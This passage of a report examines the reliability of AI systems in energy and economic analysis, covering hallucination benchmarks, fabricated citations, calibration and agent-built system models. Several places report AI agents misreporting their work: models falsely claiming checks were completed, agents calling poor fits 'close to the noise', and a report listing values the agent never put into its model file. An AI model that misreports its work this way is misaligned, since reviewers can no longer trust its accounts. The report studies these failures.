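An agent's early mistakes become inputs to its later steps. Suppose the island's demand records for February fail to download, and the agent's code skips the empty rows. The next step calculates the winter peak from December and January, another chooses a battery to match, and a third compares the battery's cost with the cable's. Each later step may be correct for the input it received. The final report gives a peak demand and a recommendation without mentioning the missing February records.

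Even rare errors matter in a long task. If an agent takes 50 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 61%. At 99.9% per step, it rises to 95%. This calculation understates the chance of success when the agent can detect its errors. When code crashes, for example, the agent receives an error message and can rewrite the code. But missing data for February produces no error message, so the agent has nothing to react to.

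A model can also lose details of its earlier work during long tasks, because it can take in only a limited amount of text at once. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, explains that earlier versions of the company's coding agent dealt with this limit by repeatedly summarising their work. Each summary could omit why an earlier fix had failed. Astra can instead keep notes and search the older text, which should make lost details easier to recover. If the user doesn't answer a question from Astra, it may make a reasonable assumption and carry on, although it waits when the decision is important. This saves time, but the analysis could then include an assumption about the battery's lifetime that nobody at the ministry had agreed to.

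The ministry also cannot rely on the agent's own account of its work. OpenAI counted how often models falsely reported completing actions or checks in a set of coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonest answers. GPT-5.6 Sol did so four times as often as Astra. Ordinary rates should be lower because the tasks were deliberately difficult, but the results show that a statement such as "I have verified the totals" can also be plausible but wrong.

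### Calibration and abstention

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues compare this with weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Calibrated confidence would help a reviewer decide what to check first. They could open the quotation behind a price marked 60% before the one behind a price marked 99%.

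A calibrated model can still get individual prices wrong. A model that is right 70% of the time and attaches "70%" to every figure is perfectly calibrated, but gives the reviewer no help in choosing which figures to check. Small chances of error also add up across a report. If a report contains 40 figures and each has an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 45%. A model can also assign high confidence to a wrong price because many websites repeat it.

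A model that is well calibrated on one kind of question may not be on another, and further training can make its calibration worse. In OpenAI's 2023 data on GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards preferred answers, and matched it less closely afterward.

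Abstention goes further, because the model leaves out answers that are too uncertain. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two older models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each gave answers that matched the reference descriptions for 38.8% of the subjects. Llama declined to answer nearly a third of the time and gave invented answers in 30% of cases. Gemma almost always answered, and gave invented answers in 58.7% of cases. Their knowledge was about equal, but Llama would have given an analyst far fewer wrong answers to find.

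A model that abstains too often is of little use. In the same test, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer about half the questions. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a small experiment with 50 questions in which telling GPT-4o to abstain when it lacked evidence eliminated invented answers, but the model also refused 10% of the questions it could have answered.

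Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable in language models. A program that used a fixed list of correct answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Their theorem applies to base models that reproduce the patterns of their training text, and developers can move a finished model away from those patterns by teaching it to abstain. The practical question is how many useful answers the model would then withhold.

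### Current scores on factual questions

The newest models make this choice differently. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from October 2026, covers fields such as business, law, health and engineering. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one costs a point and declining costs nothing, so k is 1. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54 out of 100, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Combining the published scores gives the approximate breakdown for two of them:

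| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

Fable gives more right answers than any other model in the test, but also more than four times as many wrong ones as Carbon. With no penalty for wrong answers, Fable scores 68 and Carbon 59. With a penalty of three points for each wrong answer, Fable scores 2 and Carbon 44. The two tie when the penalty is about half a point. An analyst who will look up every figure anyway might prefer Fable, while a ministry that expects some figures to go unchecked should prefer Carbon.

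Artificial Analysis calculates its published "hallucination rate" by dividing a model's wrong answers by the number of questions it did not get right, rather than by all questions. Fable's rate is therefore about 69%, although it answers only 22% of the questions wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate of all models, at 4%, but its net score is outside the top three, which implies that it got fewer than half of the questions right.

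The best independent figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes from the previous version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test, where it scored 44 and Fable 5.1 scored 43. Scores from that version can't be compared with current ones, because Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) presents this as the model's general hallucination rate and notes that nobody had independently reproduced OpenAI's numbers at the time. The benchmark seems to be narrower, because OpenAI describes Astra as three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own capabilities, which matches the two percentages. They are therefore probably weak evidence of how often Astra gets prices or emissions wrong.

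OpenAI also found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. It warns that these cases are unusually hard and don't indicate how often Astra is wrong in normal use.

Models' scores on the Omniscience test have risen quickly. When the first version came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the leader scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. GPT-5.5 later reached a net score of 20 with 57% of its answers right, so about 37% were wrong. A model can score higher while guessing more. Claude Opus 5 scored seven points more than its predecessor, but The Decoder reports that it also answered more often when uncertain, and its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%.

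These questions are all designed to be hard, and a model that looks things up should do better than one that relies on recall. A ministry can use the scores to compare models, but it can't assume that 5% or 22% of the figures in its own reports are wrong.

### Fabricated references in medical papers

Fabricated citations are one of the few kinds of error that researchers can count across a whole literature, because a cited work either exists or it doesn't. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues counted them in biomedicine and published the results in a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. Their software scanned about 2.5 million open-access papers from January 2023 to February 2026, which contained 125.6 million references. HealthDay (2026) reports that 97.1 million of these had an identifier from PubMed, a database of medical literature. The researchers checked only those references,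 leaving out the other 23%.

NZ Optics reports 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one reference in 24,000. The share of papers affected rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). According to the letter quoted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, such references are often correctly formatted and name real researchers, which makes them hard for peer reviewers to spot.

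The sharpest rise began in mid-2024, as AI writing tools were spreading. This would fit with language models being a cause, since they learn the format of a reference far better than the details of any particular paper. But the audit did not establish who or what wrote the references. Practical Neurology reports that the researchers also mention deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers, as possible explanations. These may overlap with the first, because some paper mills may also use AI.

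The count could be too high or too low. The researchers estimated how many of the flagged references were fabricated, but not how many fabrications their software missed. The audit also excluded references without a PubMed identifier, including invented ones, which probably makes the count too low. The 2026 figure covers only seven weeks. The audit didn't check whether the real references, which are far more numerous, support the sentences citing them, and open-access medical papers may differ from government reports. The audit is good evidence that fabricated references get past authors and peer reviewers, but weaker evidence of how often AI systems invent them.

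### What search and source retrieval leave unsolved

Many invented prices and references arise because a model tries to recall a rare fact from memory. A model that can search can instead find text that contains the fact, and can confirm that a paper exists before citing it. In retrieval-augmented generation, software first finds relevant passages, for example in a ministry's own files, and adds them to the model's input. Models have become good at searching. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 91.5% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Search also reduces errors in ordinary answers. For slightly older OpenAI models, CCStartup gives an error rate of up to 5.8% with web browsing and 10.9% without it.

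About half the errors remained in that comparison. Kalai and colleagues point out that training that rewards guessing still favors a guess when the search finds nothing useful, and that searching doesn't correct a miscalculation. A search can also return an outdated price or a paper that contains a fabricated reference. And a model may find the right document but copy the wrong number from it, as with the island's battery quotation. A reviewer who only confirmed that the quotation existed would then approve the wrong price.

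In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (2026), Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues at RAND, an American policy institute, gave language models claims that could be checked against published research reports. The models had to place each claim in one of six categories of truthfulness. The categories were meant to show how the models handled problems that a choice between true and false would hide, such as unsupported assertions, partial inaccuracies and conflicting opinions. Overall accuracy was between 48% and 54%.

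The systems did much better than random guessing, which would be right about 17% of the time with six categories, but they chose the wrong category about half the time. The researchers had also hoped to generate the claims automatically, but the AI systems struggled to write complex ones, and people had to correct much of their output.

The RAND team tested baseline configurations and recommends trying newer reasoning models and better retrieval, so current systems may well do better. The test is also strict because it uses six categories. A system that labels a claim unsupported when the correct label is "partly inaccurate" presumably gets no credit, although either label would prompt a reviewer to recheck the report.

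## Energy: cost estimates, data extraction and system models

Energy analysts take figures from documents, use them to estimate costs and, for large decisions, run a computer model of a whole power system. Researchers have tested AI systems on all three tasks, often with good results. Two of the studies contain mistakes in their published numbers that a reader can find with a calculator.

### Wind-siting rules

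Counties in the United States often set a minimum distance, called a setback, between a wind turbine and the nearest house, road or property line. National studies need these rules to estimate how much land remains for wind farms, but the rules are in local zoning codes that can run to hundreds of pages. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) needed about 1,500 hours of human work to collect wind and solar rules in a database. *Supporting energy policy research with large language models* (Buster, Pinchuk and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could read the codes instead.

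Their software first had GPT-4 pick out the passages about wind energy. It then asked a series of short questions that experts had written in advance, such as whether the text defines a setback, and used each answer to choose the next. A single long request worked badly. Monroe, Wisconsin, requires a turbine to stand at least 1,250 feet or 3.1 times its height, whichever is less, from a house whose owner isn't part of the project. When the researchers asked for the rule in one request, GPT-4 answered 3.1 times the height. For a 500-foot turbine, that would give a setback of 1,550 feet instead of 1,250 and make the circle of land closed to turbines around each house 54% too large.

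For the main test, two researchers who had not worked on the software read the codes of 85 counties and looked for 13 kinds of rule in each. This gave 1,105 answers to compare with GPT-4's:

| | GPT-4 reported a rule | GPT-4 reported no rule |
|---|---|---|
| The county has a rule | 325 correct, 34 with the wrong content | 42 |
| The county has no rule | 34 | 670 |

GPT-4 was right in 995 cases, or 90%. On 18 other documents, which the team had used to develop the software, it was right in 86%of cases. But most counties lack most kinds of rule, so a program that always answered "no rule" would have scored 64%. Users of the finished database mainly see the 393 rules that GPT-4 reported, of which 68, or 17%, are wrong.

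The study also reports GPT-4's recall, the share of existing rules that it found, as 81%, but the paper's own formula gives 89% for the numbers in the table. The 81% comes from counting the 34 wrong entries as misses too. That is a reasonable choice, but the paper's 75% for the development documents doesn't count wrong entries as misses, so the 81% and 75% aren't directly comparable.

People did about as well as GPT-4. When NREL checked around 20 counties in its hand-built database, 85% to 90% of the entries were correct. Buster and colleagues attribute the errors to fatigue from long, repetitive work. Even the two researchers who prepared the test disagreed about some rules and settled them by discussion. The team expected that GPT-4 could process the documents for the whole country with 50 to 100 hours of human work and about $6,000 in fees.

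GPT-4 did not always give the same answer twice. The researchers ran the software ten times on each of five counties, with the model set to always pick the most likely token. On average, 4.8% of the values still differed from the most common answer. The share was 10.8% in Beadle County, South Dakota, and zero in Palo Alto County, Iowa.

Whether a 10% error rate is acceptable depends on the use. Earlier national studies found 6.7 times as much potential for wind power under lenient siting rules as under strict ones, so a few wrong setbacks hardly affect such a comparison. But a company that bought land because of one wrong setback could lose the whole project. The researchers therefore advise developers to read the local code with a lawyer. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes on the same documents.

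### Values read from a chart

Analysts often need numbers that are published only as charts. The New Republic's *Does Generative AI "Work"?*, an essay by a critic of generative AI who works on climate and energy, describes a simple test of AI tools on this task. The writer charted known data on yearly emissions from the US power sector and asked AI tools to turn the chart back into a table. The writer then charted that table and repeated the process. After four rounds, the values for some years were off by 8%, and the average shift was about 2%.

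Each round started from the previous round's output, so the errors could build up. If they were random, a single reading would be off by about half as much as four in a row, or roughly 1% on average. This is accurate enough to show a long decline in emissions but may not be accurate enough to compare two neighbouring years. If emissions fell by 1%, a reading that was 1% too low for the first year and 1% too high for the second would show a rise. The test was informal, with one chart and no repeated trials.

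The writer could measure the drift only because they had the original data. Someone who gets the fourth table has no sign that it came from a chart that was itself made from another chart. An analyst can avoid the problem by looking for the data behind the chart. If there are none, the analyst can record that the values were read from a chart and how precise they are.

The writer also asked Claude how much a particular type of gas turbine emits per unit of electricity. The answer was close but wrong, and some of its references were correct while others were irrelevant. Analysts often put figures like this directly into cost or emissions calculations.

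### The Analytical Reliability Benchmark

The cost of hydrogen is hard to estimate because it depends on physics, finance and law. Electrolysers, which split water with electricity, use a lot of power, so the cost per kilogram depends heavily on the electricity price, as well as on the equipment, the interest rate and any subsidy. *Benchmarking Reasoning Reliability in Artificial Intelligence Models for Energy-System Analysis* (Curcio, October 2025) builds its Analytical Reliability Benchmark around these cost questions. The paper claims that consultants and investors already circulate AI-generated hydrogen forecasts without traceable data, but it doesn't identify any of these forecasts.

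The benchmark has eight types of case:

| Case | Example |
|---|---|
| One change | Electricity falls from $50 to $35 per MWh. What happens to the cost of hydrogen? |
| Opposing changes | Equipment costs rise by 20% and power prices fall by 40%. Which matters more? |
| Policy rules | Can a project that has sold its renewable-energy certificates still claim zero-carbon hydrogen? |
| Uncertainty | What is the 90% range for the cost if power prices vary by ±20%? |
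| Supply chain | Is it cheaper to deliver hydrogen as ammonia or in an organic liquid, given a US tax credit and an EU carbon levy? |
| Many changes at once | The carbon price doubles, gas rises by 40%, and interest and equipment costs change too. What happens to power costs and emissions? |
| Rewording | Should governments extend hydrogen tax credits beyond ten years? (asked in the voice of different people) |
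| False premises | A user wants quick confirmation that a project may sell its certificates and keep its low-carbon status. |

In the first example, the electricity price falls by 30%. Curcio puts electricity at about 60% of the cost of hydrogen, so the cost should fall by 60% of 30%, or 18%.

Each case contained 10 to 20 questions, about 100 in total for each model. The models had to answer in a fixed format with a number, the direction of the change, a short reason, a 90% range where it applied and a confidence level. Software calculated five sub-scores. Accuracy (30% of the total) measures whether the number or direction is right, and reasoning (30%) measures whether the causal steps are correct. Uncertainty (20%) rewards ranges that contain the true value without being too wide. Policy (15%) measures whether the answer follows the legal rules, and transparency (5%) measures whether it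 is complete and in the right format.

| Model | Overall | Accuracy | Reasoning | Uncertainty | Policy | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4/5 | 94.5 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 93.2 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.3 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.1 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Curcio considers a model that scores 90 points or more dependable and one that scores below 85 unsuitable for independent analysis. The four models did better on simple questions than on hard ones, and scores fell by about 12 points from the first two cases to the last two. When many inputs changed at once, the top two models got the direction of the effect right more than 90% of the time for most inputs, while Llama fell below 70% for several. Newer versions have since replaced all four models.

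GPT-4/5 and Claude also had perfect scores for not fabricating numbers or references, even though some questions were designed to provoke it. Gemini scored 0.96 and Llama 0.90. These results are encouraging, but there were at most 20 such questions, and a model that fabricates 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of answering 20 questions without fabricating anything.

### Recalculating the benchmark

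The overall score is a weighted average over the cases, with more weight on the harder ones. Curcio's paper has eight cases but lists only seven weights: 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.20, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.15. According to the formula next to them, they should sum to 1, but they sum to 1.35. GPT-4/5's weighted average over the five sub-scores is 0.937, and a model that scored this on every case would get about 126 points out of 100 with these weights. The published scores must therefore come from other weights. The first five weights sum to 1, so perhaps an earlier version had only five cases.

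This error probably doesn't change the ranking. GPT-4/5 leads on all five sub-scores, followed each time by Claude, Gemini and Llama in that order, so any set of positive weights would give the same ranking. Curcio also reports this order for every case, and the averages of the sub-scores are within about a point of the published totals. However, Curcio treats GPT-4 and GPT-5 as one model, although they are different models released more than two years apart, so a reader can't assign the top score of 94.5 to either.

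The answer key has a more interesting problem. In the uncertainty question, hydrogen costs $3 per kilogram, power prices vary by ±20%, and the expected 90% range is $2.40 to $3.60. That is simply $3 plus or minus 20%, which would be right if electricity were the entire cost. With the 60% share that the paper uses for its first question, a 20% change in the power price changes the cost by only 12%:

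$3 × (1 ± 0.60 × 0.20) = $2.64 to $3.36

This range is 40% narrower than the expected one. The key also requires the model to link the range to electricity's share of the cost, and a model that did so carefully would get a different answer from the key's.

The paper describes the ±20% volatility as a band within which the power price moves. The key would be correct if the 20% were instead a standard deviation, which is what volatility usually means in finance. A standard deviation measures typical variation, and prices exceed it fairly often. If power prices follow a bell curve, 90% of outcomes lie within 1.645 standard deviations. The cost would then vary by 1.645 × 20% × 60%, or 19.7%, and the range would be $2.41 to $3.59. Because the paper describes a band, the match with the key is probably a coincidence.

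The expected answer looks right at first because the numbers are round, the range is centred on $3, and ±20% appears in the question. A reviewer would find the problem only by recalculating the range with the 60% share. Although a person published it, the expected answer resembles the plausible but wrong outputs that the benchmark is supposed to detect.

Which models look overconfident also depends on the correct range. In the uncertainty case, the two leading models, GPT-4/5 and Claude, gave ranges of about ±15% on average, Gemini ±25% and Llama ±10%. GPT-4/5's and Claude's ranges were too narrow if ±20% is right, but slightly too wide if ±12% is right, in which case Llama's were only a little too narrow. Curcio reports that GPT-4/5's and Claude's ranges contained the reference value about 90% of the time and Llama's about 70%, which is hard to reconcile with the answer key's ±20%.

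The question about opposing changes has a similar weakness. It asks whether a 20% rise in the cost of renewable equipment or a 40% fall in the average power price has more effect on the levelised cost of electricity, which is the average cost of producing a unit of power over a plant's life. The expected answer is the power price, but the price at which a wind farm sells its power isn't part of the cost of producing that power. The question would make sense for the cost of hydrogen.

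Curcio also concludes that the leading models match human experts in repeatability, because their scores vary about as much as human analysts' assessments do. The benchmark tested only the four models, so it can't support that comparison.

### Six kinds of error

Curcio reviewed the wrong answers by hand and estimated how many points were lost to each kind of mistake. The largest loss, three to five points, came from confusion about the system boundary, which is the line between what a figure includes and what it leaves out. For example, hydrogen at the factory gate is cheaper than hydrogen delivered to a customer, because the customer also pays for storage and transport. The island's battery price, which covered only the cells, had the same error. Such figures become misleading only when someone compares them with figures that have a different boundary.

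Unit errors can be larger and just as hard to see. Akinpelu, Abbas and colleagues (2026) wrote 243 test questions about US electricity markets for *How Do Tool-Augmented LLM Agents Perform on Real-World Energy Analytics Tasks?* One is how much a four-hour battery can cost per megawatt of power and still earn a 13% return over 15 years. If the battery earns $100,000 per megawatt each year after running costs, 15 years of earnings are worth 6.46 times that amount at 13%, so it can cost up to $646,000 per megawatt. A four-hour battery stores four megawatt-hours for each megawatt, so this equals about $162,000 per megawatt-hour. An agent that added one letter and wrote "$646,000 per MWh" instead of "$646,000 per MW" would overstate the affordable price fourfold.

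Akinpelu and colleagues grade answers on the method and sources as well as the result, and they check that the data come from the right market and period. An agent that invents its data but happens to reach the correct number loses points for its method. They allow a tolerance on numerical answers, for example ±10%, which is sensible for a difficult forecast but can hide a material error. If an agent underestimated the cost of the island's $168 million battery by 10% and overestimated the cost of the $150 million cable by 10%, both figures would pass, but the battery would wrongly appear cheaper.

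An analysis can also misidentify the main driver of a cost. Models lost about two points for this error in Curcio's benchmark, mostly on questions where two inputs moved in opposite directions. If electricity is 60% of the cost of hydrogen and equipment is 25%, a 10% cut in the electricity price reduces the total by 6%, while a 10% cut in the equipment price reduces it by 2.5%. A report that called equipment the main driver might lead a government to subsidise electrolysers when cheaper power would reduce the cost of hydrogen more. However, all four models correctly identified the electricity price as the most important input to power costs in the many-changes case.

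Mistakes about eligibility rules reduce the score by around three points. One of Curcio's questions assumes a US tax credit of $3 per kilogram for clean hydrogen. If a plant produces hydrogen at $3 per kilogram, a model that wrongly treats it as eligible will make the hydrogen look free. The arithmetic would be correct, so a reviewer has to read the credit's conditions to catch the mistake. In the benchmark, a project that has sold its renewable-energy certificates can't also claim their environmental benefit for its own hydrogen.

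Ranges that are too narrow lose one or two points in the benchmark, but they may be more serious in practice. A ministry that sees a cost of $3.00 with a range of $2.95 to $3.05 may sign a contract that it would have postponed if the range had been $2.50 to $3.50. Both reports could have the same central estimate, and a reviewer who checked only that number would approve either one.

Finally, a result can violate physics. In an electrical grid, the current flowing into any junction must equal the current flowing out, which is Kirchhoff's current law. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) compares language models that calculated the flows through standard test grids by themselves with agents that used a solver. The flows from the language models alone violated this law. When every number came from the solver, the average imbalance at a junction was below one watt. A computer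 can run this check in moments without knowing the right answer, but only if the result includes all the flows at a junction.

### A simulated motor that creates energy

Some physical errors remain even when a model agrees with every measurement. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) gave agents a description of a device and measurements of its behavior, and asked for a simulation that behaves the same way. The agents wrote it in Modelica, a language in which engineers model a device by assembling standard parts such as springs, resistors and motors. The researchers used four simulated devices and one real switching magnet. For the simulated devices, they accepted a model if it deviated from the measurements by no more than about 1.4 times the measurement noise.

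Of 16 language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved all four simulated tasks in every attempt, while seven never came close enough to the measurements on any task they tried. The best agents can clearly do this work, but three to five attempts per task are too few to give precise success rates. Frochte and Schmidt note that three successes out of three are compatible with a true rate as low as 29%.

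One of the accepted models describes a battery that drives a load through an electric motor. Its deviation was 1.03 times the noise in every experiment supplied with the task, and it also passed five more that no agent had seen. But over 20 seconds, its motor takes in 32.9 kilojoules of electrical energy and puts out 62.1 kilojoules of mechanical energy. An analyst who used it to estimate a bus fleet's electricity demand would get only about half of what the buses need.

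The error came from using two different values for a single motor constant. In a motor of this type, this constant determines both how much voltage the motor generates at a given speed and how much torque it produces from a given current. The standard Modelica part uses one value for both, but the agent built its own version from separate parts and fitted two, 0.614 and 1.158. The voltage constant was too low, and to compensate, the agent made the battery's voltage and resistance too low by nearly the same factor. The two errors cancelled out, so the simulated current and speed matched the measurements.

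Comparing the power that enters the motor with the power that leaves it reveals the problem immediately. Checking the battery's data sheet would also have revealed it, because the battery's voltage was almost twice the one in the model. More measurements of current and speed would not have helped, because every combination of values in this family produces the same curves.

Such cases seem to be rare. The faulty system model was one of 68 with a motor or similar converter, and it came from Qwen3.8, the smallest open-weight AI model in the study (one that anyone can download and run on their own computers). The study shows that an accepted system model can create energy, but one case is not enough to estimate reliably how often this happens.

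A more common failure was much easier to detect. In 48 attempts, an agent delivered a model built from permitted parts that did not match the measurements well enough. In 40 of these, the error was already too large on the data the agent had used to fit the model. The task stated the noise level, so dividing the error by it would have shown the problem. In 23 of the 40 reports, the agent mentioned the deviation or a limitation of the model but delivered the model anyway. In 11, it described a poor fit as close to the noise. For example, one agent reported an error of 0.858 amperes when the noise was 0.5, a ratio of 1.72, and called this "at or just above the noise floor".

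The original task had not told the agents how close a fit was required. Frochte and Schmidt repeated three of the combinations of model and task that had often failed, stating the error limit in some runs. With the limit stated, 13 of 24 attempts succeeded, compared with none of nine without it. Agents that still missed the limit no longer described their fit as close to the noise. A ministry could likewise tell an agent in advance how large an error it will accept.

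An agent's report can also be accurate when its model file is wrong. In one case, the report listed values within 0.1% of the correct ones, but the agent had never copied them into the model, which still contained its starting values. When the researchers ran the file, its deviation was 750 times the noise.

### Agents that plan power systems

A power system planner must choose what to build and which risks to examine, which takes more than correct physics and knowledge of the subject. Akinpelu and colleagues cite WattWorks, a test from the Electric Power Research Institute, in which leading language models answered 83% to 86% of multiple-choice questions about power systems correctly but scored about 27 percentage points lower on open-ended technical tasks.

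*Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) tested four agents on three grid-planning tasks and found that they performed well overall. Grid planners simulate contingencies, such as the failure of a power line, to see whether the rest of the grid can cope. Some failures only make electricity more expensive. In others, the solver finds no way to run the grid within its limits, which often indicates a possible blackout. Any power engineer would treat the second kind as more serious, but the agents gave priority to cost because the prompt mentioned it first.

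Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed the fewest steps of the four agents but missed a critical contingency. Every entry on its list of dangerous failures could have been correct, so a reviewer who checked only those entries would not notice the omission. The reviewer would have to compare the list with all the lines in the grid. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) tests this weakness directly by measuring whether agents stop too early and whether they have evidence for their claims. Agents in its pilot differed on both.

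In the most ambitious test, *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents planned the power systems of Brazil, Mexico, South Africa and two parts of the United States under fixed limits on carbon emissions. An agent sets bounds on what may be built, a solver finds the cheapest mix and simulates a year of hourly operation, and a second program tests the result on typical local power lines. The agent can then revise its proposal or stop, but fixed rules decide which plans are acceptable. *LLM-Assisted Behavioural and Scenario Augmentation for Agent-Based Energy Adoption Models* (Faiud, Khaleghy and colleagues, 2026) limits the language model to drafting inputs within set bounds. Rules and people check these inputs before a conventional model calculates how many Irish dairy farms install solar panels.

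Lee and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on ten scenarios, using each model both as a single agent and as a team of agents. All 40 runs produced an acceptable plan. Within each scenario, the costs of the four plans differed by less than 0.3%, and in both Brazilian scenarios they were the same to the nearest thousand dollars.

This agreement may be due more to the solver than to the agents. Every search begins with a design that allows all available technologies at their maximum size, so the solver can find a cheap plan before an agent makes any clever decision. Lee and colleagues suggest comparing the agents with a fixed sequence of the same checks to measure how much the agents add. The local tests were clearly useful. In a separate set of 96 runs with a much looser emissions limit, 36 evaluated designs were cheaper than a design already accepted but failed a local test. In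 Texas, leaving out one line upgrade would have saved 0.22% but caused three hours of low voltage, and the agents put the upgrade back.

The acceptable plans look very different from those of national experts. For 2035, the capacities in gigawatts are:

| | National plan | Agents' plans |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, wind | 49.6 | 120.2 |
| Brazil, large-scale solar | 29.2 | 96.7 |
| Brazil, batteries | 6.6 | 0 |
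| South Africa, wind | 26.4 | 5.6–6.2 |
| South Africa, large-scale solar | 21.2 | 63.0–64.2 |

Part of the difference arises because the national plans and the agents' model count different things. Brazil's plan separately counts 78.1 gigawatts of small-scale solar, such as rooftop panels, and the agents' model has no such category for future growth. With small-scale solar included, the Brazilian plan has 107.3 gigawatts, more than the agents' 96.7. In South Africa, the same correction raises the national figure only to 37.2 gigawatts, so a large gap remains.

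For Brazil and Mexico, the researchers also applied published limits on CO₂-equivalent emissions, which include other greenhouse gases, to CO₂ alone. The researchers disclose this substitution, which makes the limits slightly looser than the published ones.

The remaining gaps could have causes other than poor planning by the agents. Their model doesn't allow new gas, coal or hydroelectric plants, and it treats anything built as available at once, without permits or construction time. National planners face different restrictions and used different assumptions about weather and when old plants will close. The checks show that the agents' plans work under the model's assumptions, but not whether Brazil could build 71 gigawatts more wind power than its planners expect by 2035. Lee and colleagues propose giving human experts and agents the same data, technologies and computing resources, and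 putting both sets of plans through the same independent checks.

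## Economics: remembered statistics, coded text and estimated effects

Economists now use language models to recall statistics, turn text into data and carry out whole analyses. An engineer can reject a simulated motor that puts out more energy than it takes in, but economists have few checks of this kind. No physical law determines how far petrol sales must fall when a tax rises, so an estimate of 2% looks as reasonable as one of 5%.

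### Which statistics a model remembers

An analyst who needs an old unemployment rate can download it from a statistics office, but asking a chatbot is quicker. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, tested how well this works for the US economy. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that has since been superseded, for quarterly values of four series going back to the 1940s. It had no access to search. They put each question to it ten times and averaged the answers. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

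| Series | 1950s | 1980s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Consumer price inflation | 1.46 | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| GDP growth | 3.68 | 2.36 | 1.07 |
| Industrial production growth | 13.45 | 5.25 | 2.60 |

The model's unemployment and inflation figures for recent years are good enough for most purposes. For GDP, it followed recessions and recoveries but missed many of the quarterly swings, and an error of one percentage point can make a weak quarter look normal. Better memory may not be the only reason the model is more accurate for recent decades than for the 1950s. The economy was more volatile in the 1950s, so a model that returned a smoothed guess would also have made larger errors for that period.

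Revisions cause an error that is harder to notice. Statistics agencies publish a first estimate of GDP growth and revise it as more data arrive. When Crane and colleagues asked for the revised figure, the model tended to return a blend of about 59% revised figure and 41% first estimate. When they asked for the first estimate, the blend was about 66% first estimate and 34% revised figure. If an agency first reported growth of 2% and later revised it to 3%, the model would on average give the revised figure as about 2.6%, which the agency never published. A reviewer who remembered either real number would probably find 2.6% believable.

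A model with a search tool can look up the figure instead, but it may find a news story about the first estimate. An analyst therefore needs to record which quarter a figure describes and when the agency published it.

### Forecasts of a past the model has read about

Testing a model's forecasts as events unfold could take ten years, so researchers often ask it to forecast the next quarter as if it were, say, February 2015, and then compare the answer with what happened. In such a test covering 1995 to 2019, Crane and colleagues found that Claude's forecasts were about as accurate as those of professional forecasters, and often somewhat better. But unlike the professionals, Claude had been trained on text written after the dates it was forecasting from.

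To look for signs of this, the researchers asked the model for each quarter's first GDP estimate and told it not to use anything from later quarters. They then compared its errors with how far growth in the following quarter differed from professional forecasts. After 1990, leaving out 2020, the model's answer was about 0.16 points higher for each percentage point by which the next quarter's growth beat the forecasts, among quarters with similar growth. Nobody could have known the next quarter's forecast error at the time. Crane and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the link appears only after they account for actual growth.

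The model also made mistakes about which data a forecaster would have had on a given day. For each day in the 60 weeks starting in January 2014, the researchers asked it which month's figure was the latest available for each of 13 indicators. On 20.2% of days, most of its answers for at least one indicator named a figure that had not yet been published. No single indicator had this problem on more than 7% of days, but the combined share was higher because the indicators had it on different days.

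Forecasts of the real future avoid the problem of memory. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMacro*, collected ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation in real time and found them "largely inaccurate and stale", although its simulated forecasts of the past were comparable to standard benchmarks. We would expect this gap if memory explained part of the simulated forecasts' success. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, argue that researchers can't separate skill from memory for periods covered by the training text, because either could produce the same forecast. They also found that telling a model to use only information from before a cut-off date doesn't prevent it from recalling later information.

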